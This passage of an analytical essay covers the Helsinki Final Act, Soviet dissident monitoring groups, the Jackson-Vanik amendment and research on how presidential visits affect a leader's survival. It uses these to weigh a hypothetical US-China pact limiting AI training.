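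A few newspapers disagreed. The Los Angeles Times reported that some people thought the declaration was worthwhile because it set a code of conduct to which others could hold the Soviet Union. Few dissidents expected that at the time. In Reason's *Diplomatic Delusions*, a Soviet human rights activist recalls seeing the Final Act as a stunning victory for Moscow. He and his friends were sure Moscow would break its promises on rights.

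Ford made things worse by declining to meet Solzhenitsyn. The State Department and the National Security Council staff had advised against it for fear of offending Moscow. Kissinger, now secretary of state, asked Ford what Americans would say if Brezhnev "entertained someone trying to overthrow you." In public, the White House blamed the president's schedule. Reporters pointed out that Ford had found time for the soccer player Pelé, and one asked why he had also made time for two Soviet generals on the anniversary of a polar flight, according to a transcript in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Solzhenitsyn on Detente* (1975).

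Max Friedersdorf, Ford's liaison to Congress, told him that if détente could not survive a meeting with Solzhenitsyn, it would collapse over something else. He seems to have been right. In August the White House denied that it had promised Moscow not to exploit Solzhenitsyn's departure from the Soviet Union. If that denial was true, no agreement required Ford to avoid him, and American officials were censoring themselves to please Brezhnev. The journalist Ted Lipien (2017), in *SOLZHENITSYN Target of KGB Propaganda and Censorship by Voice of America*, accuses Voice of America, the US government's radio station, of doing the same by restricting readings from Solzhenitsyn's work.

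The Baltic question went wrong in a similar way. Ford told the émigré leaders on 25 July that the United States had never recognized the annexation of the Baltic states and was not doing so now. The draft of his departure speech for the next day repeated this assurance, and the press had advance copies. But Kissinger was furious because he thought the sentence would insult the Soviets, and Ford left it out. Jackson concluded that Brezhnev had intimidated the president or Kissinger had cajoled him. American policy had not changed, but the omission made it harder for Ford to convince anyone of that.

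Reagan used the Helsinki controversy against Ford in the 1976 race for the Republican nomination, and so did the Democratic candidate, Jimmy Carter, in the general election. In a televised debate, Ford then denied that the Soviet Union dominated Eastern Europe. Kline (2014), in *The Promises We Keep*, calls that answer the most damaging part of the controversy and thinks the controversy played a critical role in Ford's defeat. Snyder says more cautiously that it contributed, which is probably as much as anyone can say about a close election held two years after Watergate.

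### How Kissinger and Ford answered

Kissinger mainly argued that the United States could not wait for the Soviet Union to reform before trying to prevent nuclear war. Nixon had also argued that agreements would gradually give Moscow a larger stake in stability (Nixon Foundation, 2016). Kissinger preferred quiet diplomacy on human rights because he thought a great power would grant a private request more readily than a public demand. His best evidence was that Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union had risen from a few hundred people in 1968 to about 35,000 in 1973.

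Quiet diplomacy works only if the other government believes the request is serious. According to Radchenko, Kissinger told Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, that Republicans had never been attached to such "silly things" as human rights. Moscow had little reason to make concessions on human rights if the secretary of state described them that way.

Ford (1975) gave the fullest defense of the Helsinki trip in *Text of Remarks at a Meeting With Representatives of Americans*, the statement he read to the émigré leaders. He said that in the nuclear age "our primary task is to reduce the danger of unprecedented destruction." He said most of that work belonged to the arms talks and called Helsinki more modest. The Final Act was not a treaty and was not legally binding. He argued that the West was promising only what it already did, while the communist governments were publicly promising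 their people more freedom, which would give the world a "yardstick" for judging them. If it all failed, he said, Europe would be no worse off.

Ford was right that the Final Act did not legally recognize the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. Snyder writes that many critics "incorrectly believed" it did. Snyder adds that Moscow had already secured many of its aims through earlier treaties with West Germany.

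He had a weaker answer to the complaint about propaganda. Congressman Edward Derwinski assured the émigrés that American radio stations would broadcast the statement to Eastern Europe, but even Kissinger expected Moscow to benefit more from the ceremony. He had warned Ford in a memorandum that "the solemnity of the occasion will favor the Soviet Union," because the Soviet message, that peace had arrived, was so simple. Kissinger agreed with the émigrés that the ceremony would help Moscow, but he thought it was worth going ahead anyway.

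### The Jackson-Vanik amendment

Jackson got his test of linkage when Congress passed an amendment by him and Congressman Charles Vanik in December 1974. Ford signed it in January 1975. It denied normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Sakharov had urged Congress to adopt it because he thought the right to leave was the key to an open society. The New York Review of Books essay added that a government whose scientists could leave would have to treat them better.

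The Soviet government replied in January 1975 that the 1972 trade agreement would not take effect. Yankelevich reports that Jewish emigration fell from 20,000 in 1974 to 13,000 in 1975, and that Brezhnev claimed the United States had lost two billion dollars in contracts to Europe and Japan over two years. Supporters of quiet diplomacy concluded from this that public pressure had backfired.

The timing doesn't fit that explanation very well. Emigration had already dropped from about 35,000 in 1973 to 20,000 in 1974, before the amendment became law. Congress also limited lending to the Soviet Union to $300 million at about the same time, which gave Moscow less reason to cooperate regardless of the amendment. And in 1973, while Congress was still considering the amendment, the Soviet government stopped collecting a heavy tax it had imposed on educated emigrants the year before, apparently because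 of the threat that the amendment would pass.

Later emigration figures don't settle the argument either. About 51,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1979 and fewer than 1,000 in 1984, though the amendment was in force in both years. Emigration seems to have depended more on relations with Washington, and on what Moscow hoped to get next, than on the amendment.

Yankelevich gives a plausible reason why the threat might have worked better than the law. He thinks the Soviet authorities were prepared to let several hundred thousand Jews leave as a gesture of goodwill, but not to grant every citizen a right to leave. They could make a gesture without admitting anything and withdraw it later, whereas a universal right would have weakened their control. Sakharov did not accept that the drop in emigration proved pressure useless. He said that pressure had to be sustained, that the West had to be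 united, and that it should expect Moscow to retaliate. The West was not united, since European and Japanese companies were taking the contracts.

The Jackson-Vanik amendment linked emigration to trade, which Moscow wanted but could do without. Congress never made SALT I depend on emigration, so the episode doesn't show whether Brezhnev would have accepted a rights clause in an arms treaty.

### SALT I and the dissidents

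Repression worsened around the time of the 1972 summit. But the Marxist dissident Roy Medvedev, in *Problems of Democratization and Detente*, dates the Soviet Union's brief and limited democratization to 1961–67, so the thaw had ended well before Nixon arrived in Moscow. He also found that détente and trade did not automatically increase freedom, which is a weaker claim than saying they reduced it.

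Détente may still have made the crackdown harsher. The New Republic's *Detente and Dissent* reported in 1973 that the Kremlin was trying to show its people that better relations abroad did not mean more freedom at home. That year the Soviet government put two dissidents, Pyotr Yakir and Viktor Krasin, on trial for telling Westerners about Soviet abuses. The Stalin Digital Archive lists a report by the KGB's chief, Yuri Andropov, under the title "Détente and the need to neutralize Sakharov and Solzhenitsyn," which suggests that the KGB also saw a connection. If this account is right, the regime endangered dissidents more out of fear of what its citizens might learn from foreigners than out of a greater sense of security.

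Little of this depended on SALT I. Trade, visits and foreign journalists gave the KGB reason to be cautious and gave Western scientists leverage, and they would have done so without the agreement. SALT I brought the Soviet government no money and gave the police no new powers. It gave Brezhnev a summit that Soviet newspapers could celebrate, but there is no good evidence that this changed what Soviet citizens thought of him. Dissidents such as Sakharov also could not use the agreement against the government, because imprisoning their friends did not violate it.

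Sakharov's larger prediction, that Western trade under détente would make the Soviet Union stronger but no freer, was never fully tested because the trade agreement collapsed in January 1975. He might have been right about trade even if SALT I did no harm.

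## The Helsinki Final Act and the dissidents who used it

The Helsinki Final Act, which 35 governments signed on 1 August 1975, gave Soviet dissidents a promise to respect human rights that Brezhnev himself had signed. Within two years, citizens of several communist countries were recording how their rulers broke that promise, and by 1990 most of those rulers had lost power. Defenders of deals with dictatorships like to cite the agreement because the Americans who urged Ford to stay home had expected it to strengthen Soviet rule. The example only partly supports the defenders' case, because the dissidents used the human rights clauses rather than the security ones, and SALT I, an arms control agreement, had given them nothing to quote against their government.

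### What Moscow wanted and what it signed

The Soviet Union had been asking for a European security conference since 1954. According to *The Helsinki Process* (Fry, 1993), by the early 1970s it hoped to gain more influence in Western Europe, general acceptance of the frontiers left by the Second World War, and some control over its allies' dealings with the West. The Soviet economy could not supply the technology that Eastern Europe needed, and Brezhnev preferred that these countries buy it within a framework Moscow had helped to design. Dobrynin, his ambassador in Washington, later recalled that Brezhnev was also looking forward to the publicity at home.

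NATO replied in December 1969 that it also wanted to discuss the freer movement of people, ideas and information. A US government paper in the Ford Library overstates the American role when it credits "energetic efforts by the United States, our allies, and the neutral states" for getting humanitarian questions onto the agenda. Kissinger told Ford in August 1974 that the conference was "meaningless," and Fry thinks the West Europeans saw the value of these provisions first, while the neutral countries brokered the compromises.

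The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975) took two years to negotiate and covers subjects ranging from the peaceful settlement of disputes to the teaching of foreign languages. Its core is a list of ten principles. Moscow got what it most wanted in Principle III, under which the signatories regard one another's frontiers as "inviolable" and promise not to assault them. Principle VI rules out intervention, "direct or indirect, individual or collective," in another state's internal affairs. Soviet diplomats could cite it against any foreigner who complained about a trial in Moscow.

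Other governments qualified both of these. Principle I allows frontiers to change "by peaceful means and by agreement," which mattered most to West Germany because it left room for reunification. The ban on intervention in Principle VI applies to states "regardless of their mutual relations," so it also covers interventions against allies, such as the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Principle VII commits every signatory to respect human rights, including freedom of thought and religion, and confirms "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights." All ten principles apply equally, and governments have to interpret each in the light of the others. Moscow therefore had no good basis in the text for using Principle VI to cancel Principle VII, though it kept trying for more than a decade.

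The delegates had sorted their proposals into "baskets," and the third covered family reunification, travel, information and culture. Most of its promises are cautious. Governments "intend" to simplify exit procedures "gradually." They also expressed the hope that cross-border radio broadcasting would keep expanding, but Moscow still jammed Western stations. The clauses on journalists are firmer. Governments promised to make visas and travel easier for foreign reporters, give them more chances to talk to their sources, and not expel them for doing their jobs.

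No court could enforce any of this. The signatories declared that the Final Act was "not eligible for registration" with the United Nations as a treaty, and they set no penalty for breaking it. But they made two procedural promises that later mattered a good deal. Each government would publish the text and make it known "as widely as possible," and all would send representatives to Belgrade in 1977 to discuss how well they had carried it out.

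In a book roundtable that the Brazilian blog Diplomatizzando reposted as *Acordo de Helsinque e o fim da Guerra Fria* (2020), Vladislav Zubok, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, discusses why Brezhnev accepted this. He thinks Brezhnev was fixated on the conference's success because he wanted international agreements to support his legitimacy at home, and so he pressed his negotiators to finish quickly. His colleagues apparently trusted the police to deal with whatever followed. Brezhnev's desire for legitimacy from abroad, which the American critics feared, therefore also made him a worse negotiator.

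### How a complaint reached a review meeting

The Soviet government kept its promise to publish the Final Act, and newspapers in Moscow and the East European capitals printed it. Few citizens had ever seen the human rights treaties that the Soviet Union had signed earlier. Andrei Sinyavsky, a writer who had spent seven years in prison for publishing his essays in the West, wept when he first read the Act because he thought the West had abandoned Eastern Europe again. After rereading it, he decided that it could expand freedom in the communist countries if the West insisted on it. In Paris he told this to a group of American legislators, who recorded it in the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Report of the Study Mission to Europe* (1976).

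On 12 May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov announced in Sakharov's apartment that he and ten others would monitor how the Soviet Union carried out the agreement. The Moscow Helsinki Group, as it became known, was the first such group. Orlov chose members who could speak for different causes, including those of Jews who wanted to emigrate, national minorities and religious believers. Within a year, people in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia had formed their own groups.

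Czechoslovakia followed in January 1977, when about 240 people, including the playwright Václav Havel, signed a declaration called Charter 77. (Chinese dissidents later modeled their Charter 08 on it.) The signatories pointed out that two United Nations covenants on human rights had come into force in Czechoslovakia in 1976 and that the government had printed them in its official register of laws. The government had confirmed these covenants at Helsinki, but they were binding treaties in their own right, so the Final Act deserves only part of the credit for Charter 77.

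Suppose officials in a provincial Soviet town had refused to let a family join relatives abroad. The family might hear about the Moscow group on Radio Liberty, an American station that broadcast in Russian, and send the group a written complaint or go to Moscow to find a member. The members checked the story when they could, sometimes by traveling there. They then wrote a report that described the case, identified the parts of the Final Act and Soviet law that the officials had broken, and called on the other signatories to act.

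The group made 35 copies of each report. It sent one to Brezhnev and the rest to the other signatories' embassies in Moscow, all by registered mail. Members also gave reports to Western correspondents, and the radio stations broadcast the news back into the Soviet Union. In Washington, a government commission translated the documents and passed them on to other signatories. A diplomat from one of those countries could then raise the family's case at Belgrade. The group produced 195 reports in six years.

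Congress had created that body, usually called the US Helsinki Commission, in June 1976, largely through the efforts of Representative Millicent Fenwick. Its members visited 18 signatory countries in November, but the Warsaw Pact governments refused to let them in. They heard mixed reports in Western Europe. The communist governments had a "minimal record of concrete compliance," and recent émigrés gave details suggesting that leaving was harder and more dangerous than ever. But Western diplomats could now raise subjects their counterparts had previously refused to discuss. According to press reports, thousands of East Germans were citing the Final Act in applications to emigrate.

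West European officials also told the visitors about junior communist functionaries who had warned their superiors that Helsinki ruled out a planned action. The commission admitted that this kind of deterrence is very hard to document, and its informants had helped negotiate the agreement and wanted it to look like a success. The applications from East Germany are better evidence that the text changed behavior, because the applicants took a risk by signing them.

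The Belgrade meeting lasted from October 1977 to March 1978. Arthur Goldberg, who led the American delegation, named individual dissidents in the sessions. This made some allies who preferred quiet diplomacy uncomfortable, and the Soviet delegation called it interference in Soviet internal affairs. The meeting's closing document did not mention human rights, and the delegates agreed on little except to meet again in Madrid in 1980. Private citizens in the United States founded Helsinki Watch, which later became Human Rights Watch, in 1978 to prepare evidence for the Madrid meeting.

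### The destruction of the Moscow group

The KGB was worried about Helsinki before any monitoring group existed. In December 1975 Andropov gave the Politburo a report on how to keep dissent in check now that the Soviet Union had signed the Final Act. According to the National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016), he reported that the country had 860 political prisoners and that the KGB had given 63,108 people "prophylactic treatment," usually a warning, between 1971 and 1974. He estimated that there were hundreds of thousands of "hostile elements" and said the authorities would have to keep jailing dissidents whatever foreigners thought.

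Anatoly Chernyaev, a party official who heard about the report, wrote in his diary that Andropov, the head of the KGB, wanted to justify the arrests to his colleagues. Western governments and even the French and Italian communist parties were protesting. If Chernyaev was right, foreign criticism had already forced Andropov to defend repression.

For six months the KGB mostly watched the Moscow group. Andropov's first report on it, from November 1976, blames Western intelligence services for trying to create the appearance of an "internal opposition" in the Soviet Union (Bukovsky Archive, *Goals of Helsinki Groups*, 2018). By 5 January 1977, according to a summary in the archive's *How to halt Helsinki Groups*, the KGB was proposing ways to stop the group and its offshoots in Ukraine and Lithuania, and the arrests began within weeks.

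In May 1978 a Moscow court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labor camp and five years of internal exile for anti-Soviet agitation. Two months later Anatoly Shcharansky, who had campaigned for Jewish emigration, received three years in prison and ten in a camp, partly for treason. By April 1982, courts had sentenced ten members to a combined 54 years in prisons and camps and 40 years of exile. Others emigrated under pressure. The government revoked the citizenship of Petro Grigorenko, a former Soviet general, while he was abroad for medical treatment.

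At the end of 1981, only three members of the Moscow Helsinki Group were still free in the Soviet Union. One of them, the lawyer Sofia Kalistratova, was 75 when prosecutors opened a case against her. In September 1982 Yelena Bonner, Sakharov's wife, announced that the group was ending its work. The CIA judged in 1985 that the Soviet government had "effectively repressed" open human rights activity.

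The timing of the trials gives some idea of how much the review meetings restrained Moscow. The KGB arrested Orlov before the Belgrade meeting, but his trial began only two months after it closed, and Moscow may have been trying to avoid bad publicity while the delegates were sitting. If so, it had stopped worrying by the Madrid meeting of November 1980 to September 1983, during which courts handed down five of the ten sentences. Détente had collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, so Moscow had much less Western goodwill to lose.

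The monitoring groups were also easy to destroy. Members signed their reports with their own names because they believed they were exercising a right, so the KGB did not have to search for them. In 1985, an observer would have had good reason to think the Final Act had done these people more harm than good.

### What changed from 1986 to 1989

Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. In the autumn of 1986, his government took Orlov out of exile and sent him to the United States as part of a deal that resolved a spy scandal and cleared the way for Gorbachev's summit with President Reagan at Reykjavik. The Soviet government freed Orlov because Washington asked for him when Gorbachev wanted a deal, and did not yet admit that he had been right.

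The third review meeting opened in Vienna that November. Anatoly Marchenko, a founding member of the Moscow group who was serving a ten-year sentence, had been on hunger strike since August and had appealed to the delegates. He wanted the Soviet Union to release all its political prisoners. He died in prison in December. Later that month Gorbachev allowed Sakharov to return to Moscow from exile in Gorky, and in early 1987 the government began to free political prisoners in large numbers. Marchenko's death embarrassed Gorbachev and probably sped up the releases, but Gorbachev had his own reasons for them. Zubok reports that Gorbachev told conservative colleagues that the Soviet Union could not have a real détente with the West unless it let dissidents go and opened up its society.

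When the Vienna meeting opened, Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, proposed that Moscow host a human rights conference. Western governments were skeptical, but the proposal gave them something to withhold. They agreed only when the meeting ended in January 1989. By then the Soviet Union had stopped jamming Western radio stations and was letting many more people emigrate. The governments at Vienna also agreed that any of them could ask another for information about an individual human rights case and expect an answer. Vienna is the best example of a review meeting winning concessions, but they came more than thirteen years after Helsinki.

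In 1990 Russia's highest court annulled Orlov's conviction. The judges found that his letters had criticized officials for violating international human rights agreements, and that such criticism was not a crime.

Gorbachev told the United Nations in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would no longer use force to keep its allies communist. By the end of 1989 the ruling parties of Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Romania had all lost their monopoly on power, and Havel was president of Czechoslovakia.

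### The historians' dispute

*The Helsinki Effect* (Thomas, 2001) argues that the human rights norms in the Final Act contributed directly to the fall of communism. The norms changed what East and West talked about and gave opposition groups a common platform. *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (Snyder) puts more weight on the network of activists who persuaded governments on both sides to take human rights seriously. In a review of the book, Bloed (2023) notes that Snyder treats this activism as an important cause of the Cold War's end, but not the only one.

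Morgan's *The Final Act* focuses mainly on the diplomacy. He thinks Moscow wanted the agreement to restore the Soviet bloc's legitimacy and instead accepted principles that undermined it. He also rejects the usual summary, that the West traded acceptance of borders for promises on rights, because the agreement "established the rules for revising" the status quo. But he is the most careful of the three about causes, and writes that the agreement did not end the Cold War.

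In an interview published as Princeton University's *Perspective on* (2009), Stephen Kotkin, a Princeton historian of the Soviet Union, explains the fall of communism in 1989 without mentioning Helsinki. He points out that the dissidents had been just as heroic in 1979 and 1985, when communism did not fall. His explanation starts with the economic contest with the West, which the communist countries lost badly. Their governments borrowed Western money to modernize, could not sell enough to repay it, and borrowed more. Officials stopped believing in the system, and when Gorbachev withdrew Soviet protection, they gave up almost as soon as crowds appeared. Kotkin compares this to a bank run. In an extract from his book on Far Outliers' *1989* (2023), he calls civil society "more a consequence than a primary cause" of the revolutions.

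The historian Timothy Garton Ash, who stood in the crowds in Warsaw, Budapest, Berlin and Prague, answered him in The New York Review of Books. He argued that states can live with large debts for a long time, and that East Germany could have survived for years if a different Soviet leader had been willing to pay for it. He also objected to the idea that nobody led the crowds. Havel and his friends formed Civic Forum within days of the first big demonstration in Prague, and 300,000 people chanted Havel's name. I find this convincing about Czechoslovakia, but it defends the dissidents, not the Final Act. Garton Ash's list of the people and policies that others credit for 1989 includes the Polish pope and Reagan but not Helsinki.

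The wording of the dissidents' own documents favors the accounts of Thomas and Snyder. The monitoring groups formed soon after the Final Act, named themselves after it and based their complaints on its clauses. This shows that the agreement shaped dissent, but not that dissent brought down the governments.

Comparisons between countries support Kotkin's view. Romania signed the Final Act, and its government fell within days in December 1989, although Kotkin describes its opposition as "minuscule" in a passage quoted by the bookseller Biblio. Albania refused to attend the conference, and communist rule ended there soon afterward. China had signed nothing like the Final Act, and when about a million people protested in Beijing in 1989, its leaders used the army against them and stayed in power. These comparisons suggest that a country did not need Helsinki monitors to end communist rule, but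 they are rough, because the Romanians and Albanians had just watched their neighbors' governments collapse.

The reasons Soviet leaders gave each other support a middle position. Gorbachev's argument to his colleagues about releasing dissidents suggests that Moscow had learned from years of Western complaints what it would have to give up for détente. There is less evidence that the Final Act influenced his biggest decisions. Zubok reports historian Gottfried Niedhart's view that nobody has shown it influenced Gorbachev when he accepted a united Germany in NATO. Zubok adds that Brezhnev and the Soviet elite saw themselves as Europeans and wanted Europe's acceptance, while China's leaders have always resisted the Helsinki principles. This difference is a serious problem for anyone who expects Beijing to respond as Moscow did.

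### Poland's strikes as a test

Kotkin calls Poland the "grand exception" because it had a large and organized opposition. If the Final Act was a main cause of 1989, its influence should be easiest to find there. But Polish workers were striking before the Act existed. Shipyard workers on the Baltic coast walked out over food prices in December 1970, and the unrest brought down the party leader. In June 1976, the year after the Act was signed, strikers forced the government to withdraw another round of price increases.

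In August 1980, after another rise in meat prices, strikers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk drew up 21 demands. The first was for free trade unions, and it cited an International Labour Organization convention that Poland's communist government had ratified. Another cited the guarantee of free speech in the Polish constitution. None cited the Helsinki Final Act. Like Charter 77, the strikers were holding their government to an agreement it had signed, but the labour convention suited them better.

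The Final Act probably helped the Polish opposition indirectly. After the 1976 strikes, intellectuals founded the Workers' Defense Committee to support workers who had lost their jobs or gone to prison. Young people in Warsaw also formed a committee that monitored the Helsinki accords and circulated underground reports. The Workers' Defense Committee's contacts in the factories helped the strikes of 1980 grow into Solidarity, a union with about ten million members. Poland's leader, Edward Gierek, depended on Western loans and had reason to avoid mass arrests that would anger Western governments. The loans may well have protected activists more than the Final Act did.

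In December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law and interned thousands of Solidarity's members. Western delegates condemned him at the Madrid meeting, but he did not back down. New strikes in 1988 led to talks, and Solidarity won the partly free election of June 1989. That August, Gorbachev told Poland's last communist leader by telephone that another round of martial law was impossible. The Final Act had been in force in 1981 too, but by 1989 the Soviet leader had changed and eight more years of economic failure had passed.

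### What the mechanism needed

Soviet dissidents could use the Helsinki Final Act because Principle VII and the third basket contained commitments on human rights. Those commitments were in the text only because other governments had spent two years insisting on them. The clauses on frontiers and non-intervention gave Brezhnev the ceremony he wanted but were of no use to his citizens. A pact that limited the training of AI systems and contained no rights clause would be closer to SALT I, so its defenders cannot count on it to help dissidents as Helsinki did. Even with the rights clauses, Helsinki's effect depended on several other things.

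1. The signatories had to publish the text at home. A promise in a foreign ministry's archive would have been no use to a family applying to emigrate.

2. Some citizens had to be willing to go to prison for quoting it, and there were never very many of them.

3. Information had to get out of the country and back in again. Foreign correspondents, embassies and radio stations made this possible, and a government with better control over communications could have prevented much of it.

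4. Foreign governments had to take up the complaints. Kissinger would have preferred not to, and it took an act of Congress to create a staff whose job was to collect them.

5. There had to be another meeting. Belgrade achieved almost nothing, but because the delegates had agreed to meet in Madrid, activists had a reason to keep collecting evidence.

6. The regime had to want something from the other signatories badly enough to make concessions for it. In the early 1980s the text, the radio stations and the review meetings were all in place, and the KGB destroyed the Moscow group anyway.

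## What a meeting with the US president does for a leader's hold on power

In 1975, both Kissinger and the émigré leaders expected the Helsinki ceremony to help Brezhnev, but none of them could say how much. Malis and Smith, two political scientists at New York University, have since tried to measure how much such occasions help a ruler. In *State Visits and Leader Survival* (2021), they found that leaders who met the US president were much less likely to lose power.

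### The 50 to 70 percent estimate

Malis and Smith took their list of meetings from State Department records for 1960 to 2013. They counted any face-to-face meeting with the president, in the United States or abroad, that had some public component. Each observation is one leader in one year, and the outcome is whether that leader lost office, by an election, a coup or any other means. The main analysis covers 1,156 leaders and 955 removals over 6,023 leader-years, so about 16 percent of leaders lost office in a typical year.

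Presidents tend to meet leaders of rich and calm countries, so a simple comparison would mislead. Malis and Smith therefore adjusted for economic growth, income, population, political institutions, the leader's age, income from natural resources and the timing of elections. They also adjusted for recent protests, strikes, riots and purges, and for American trade, aid and alliances. With these adjustments, a meeting was associated with a 51 to 70 percent lower risk of removal, depending on the kind of visit and the statistical model. For a leader who would otherwise have a 10 percent chance of losing power in a given year, that would mean a 3 to 5 percent chance.

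The drop was larger for coups and other irregular removals. When the president traveled to the leader's country, the risk of an irregular removal was about 83 percent lower. But the data included only 182 such removals, and the margin of error runs from a reduction of roughly 20 percent to one of more than 95 percent.

### Confidence without approval

Malis and Smith think visits help leaders stay in power by discouraging their opponents. Someone considering a coup or a protest doesn't know how strong the leader is, and failure can mean prison or death. Suppose a general would lose twice as much from a failed coup as he would gain from a successful one. He should act only if he thinks the chance of success is above about 67 percent. If he puts it at 70 percent and a visit by the US president lowers his estimate to 60 percent, he should no longer attempt the coup.

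The general has reason to take the visit seriously. A president has little time to spare, and the leader usually has to stay in office for the president to get what he wants from him. A president also looks foolish if he embraces someone who falls a month later. He has sources the general lacks, since the United States was spending about $75 billion a year on intelligence. He might know that the leader is healthier than the rumors suggest, or that more foreign aid is on its way.

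A meeting can have this effect even if the president disapproves of the leader. The general may believe that the president despises the leader and still conclude that a coup would fail. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, the French president, later called a state visit involving the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu an "unavoidable calamity." Malis and Smith point out that he could easily have avoided it if he had expected Ceaușescu to fall.

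US dealings with Nicaragua show the difference between public visits and material support. US presidents exchanged visits with the dictator Anastasio Somoza in four years between 1967 and 1971, and Nixon sent his secretary of state in 1973. The visits then stopped as the Sandinista rebels gained strength and Somoza's human rights record worsened. The United States kept sending him aid and covert help until he fell in 1979. It still wanted him to win, but no president wanted to appear in public with a man who might lose. In early 2011, when crowds in Egypt were demanding that Hosni Mubarak leave office, the Obama administration sent a former ambassador to talk to him rather than a serving official.

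This distinction matters for an AI survival pact because the usual way to limit the damage of signing with a dictatorship is to criticize it at the same time. An American president could sign a pact in Beijing and condemn the internments in Xinjiang that evening. The condemnation would show that he didn't approve of the Communist Party's rule, but it would give a Chinese opponent of the Party no reason to think he expected that rule to end. Similarly, Ford told the émigrés that he did not accept the annexation of the Baltic states, but he gave nobody there a reason to think that Soviet rule was weak.

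Criticism might even strengthen the signal. Malis and Smith found that visits had the largest effect for leaders whom US human rights reports criticized most. They argue that a president would meet such an unattractive partner only if he saw no prospect of dealing with someone else.

### Were these leaders already safe?

Malis and Smith distinguish two reasons why leaders who meet the US president might stay in power longer. One is selection, meaning that presidents choose to meet leaders who were going to last anyway. The other is deterrence, meaning that the visit itself discourages challengers, and only in this case would a summit help a dictator stay in power.

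Presidents are selective about whom they meet. They met fewer leaders who were elderly, who faced an election that year or whose countries had recently had unrest. Statistical adjustments can remove the effect of public facts like these, but not the effect of secret intelligence, which the theory assumes presidents use. If that intelligence is accurate, visits will predict survival even if opponents ignore them. The better informed the president is, the harder it is to tell whether a visit protected a leader or only predicted that the leader would stay in power.

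Malis and Smith offer several pieces of evidence against the idea that presidents were only choosing to meet leaders who were already likely to stay in power. The risk of losing office fell more in countries that had seen unrest the year before, and the risk of a coup fell more than the risk of an ordinary departure. They argue that presidents would have guessed wrong most often in these cases, so the link should have been weaker if it only reflected whom they chose to meet. That is reasonable but not decisive, since a president may visit an unstable country only when his information about it is unusually good. Malis and Smith also used the change in presidents' priorities between their first and second terms, which alters whom they meet for reasons that have little to do with the other leader's strength. The results agreed with the main estimate.

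There is better evidence that the benefit of a visit isn't just money. American aid did not rise after a president visited a leader's country, yet the leader's risk of removal fell. Visits were also associated with a lower risk of removal among leaders who received no American aid.

Yearly data may exaggerate the effect, because a leader overthrown in February has had only a few weeks to meet the president that year. The real deterrent effect is probably smaller than 50 to 70 percent, though the study gives good reason to think it exists. It may also be brief. In a summary for the journal, Malis and Smith describe a lower risk of removal "that same year," whereas an AI pact would need to last for decades.

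### When a leader pays for the visit

Leaders often give something in return for a visit. Malis and Smith found that visiting leaders' countries moved closer to the United States in United Nations votes the following year and bought more American goods. In 2011 Gabon cast a crucial vote in the Security Council for military intervention in Libya, and President Ali Bongo was invited to the White House that June.

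*Quid Pro Quo Diplomacy* (Malis and Smith, 2024) uses a mathematical model to examine why a diplomatic visit would impress anyone if the leader made a concession to get it. In the model, a leader and a foreign power bargain over a concession, the foreign power decides whether to visit, and a domestic challenger then decides whether to act. The larger the concession, the more willing the foreign power is to visit a leader whose prospects look poor. If the concession is large enough, the foreign power will visit even when its intelligence on the leader's prospects is as unfavorable as it could be, so the challenger learns nothing from the visit.

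When the challenger can watch the whole negotiation, the leader does best to offer nothing for a visit. A visit would help him, but a refusal would show that the foreign power thinks he is weak, and on average seeking one raises his risk of removal. Leaders therefore make such deals only in private, and even a private negotiation can hurt them. If everyone knows that the foreign power wants something from the leader, people will take the absence of a visit as a sign that he is weak. He then has to make large concessions to get one, and may end up worse off than if he had no diplomatic contacts. Malis and Smith call this a "diplomatic resource curse."

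In 2016, Ilham Aliyev, the president of Azerbaijan, wanted a private meeting with President Obama during a nuclear security summit in Washington. American officials asked him to release political prisoners first. He released two and in return got a meeting with the vice president. A month later he imprisoned two other activists.

This model suggests that an AI pact might do less for President Xi Jinping than other kinds of summit. If Chinese officials knew that Beijing had accepted limits on its AI companies to get the meeting, they would learn less from it about Xi's strength. The model also implies that a visitor needs less confidence that a leader will stay in power when the leader's successors would have to honor the deal. Washington would have good reason to sign a pact that bound any Chinese government even if US officials thought Xi might fall within a year, so the signature would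 reveal little about his prospects, and less than a personal understanding between the two presidents would.

But the model assumes a strong visitor and a weaker host, and leaves out the visitor's political needs, so it describes the United States and China poorly. When President Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, he backed away from earlier calls to stop Chinese nationals from buying American farmland and to limit the number of Chinese students, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Is Beijing the world's living room* (2026). Chinese media then publicized the anger this caused among his supporters. Here the visitor seems to have made concessions for the meeting, and a visitor who does that presumably expects the host to stay in power for a while.

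### Russian visits and African travelers

*Giving a hand to autocrats* (2025), by Ali Balci and Bülent Aras, examines Russia's high-level visits to authoritarian governments from 1991 to 2023, using data the two collected. Unrest usually keeps foreign visitors away, but it made an authoritarian government more likely to receive a Russian one. The pattern was tied to Russia's rivalry with the United States, especially after revolutions in the early 2000s removed several governments friendly to Moscow.

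These results concern when Russian leaders travel, so they don't establish that the visits kept any host in power, but they complicate the idea that a visit shows the visitor's confidence in the host. An opponent who knows that Russian leaders visit friendly leaders who are in trouble would not conclude that the host is safe, though he might expect help to follow. What people infer from a visit depends on why they think the visitor came. If Chinese citizens believed that an American president had come to Beijing because he was frightened of AI, they might infer very little about the Party.

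Some partners are also a political liability. Corda and Casiraghi found that African leaders who stressed national sovereignty met the former colonial power less often, but only where their countries had other trading partners to turn to. They identified these leaders from experts' ratings of how far each government relied on nationalist ideology. They did not test whether meeting less often helped anyone stay in office, but their findings suggest that rulers think about how each meeting will look at home. A Chinese leader who has built support on standing up to Washington would have to do the same.

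### Would it work for Xi Jinping?

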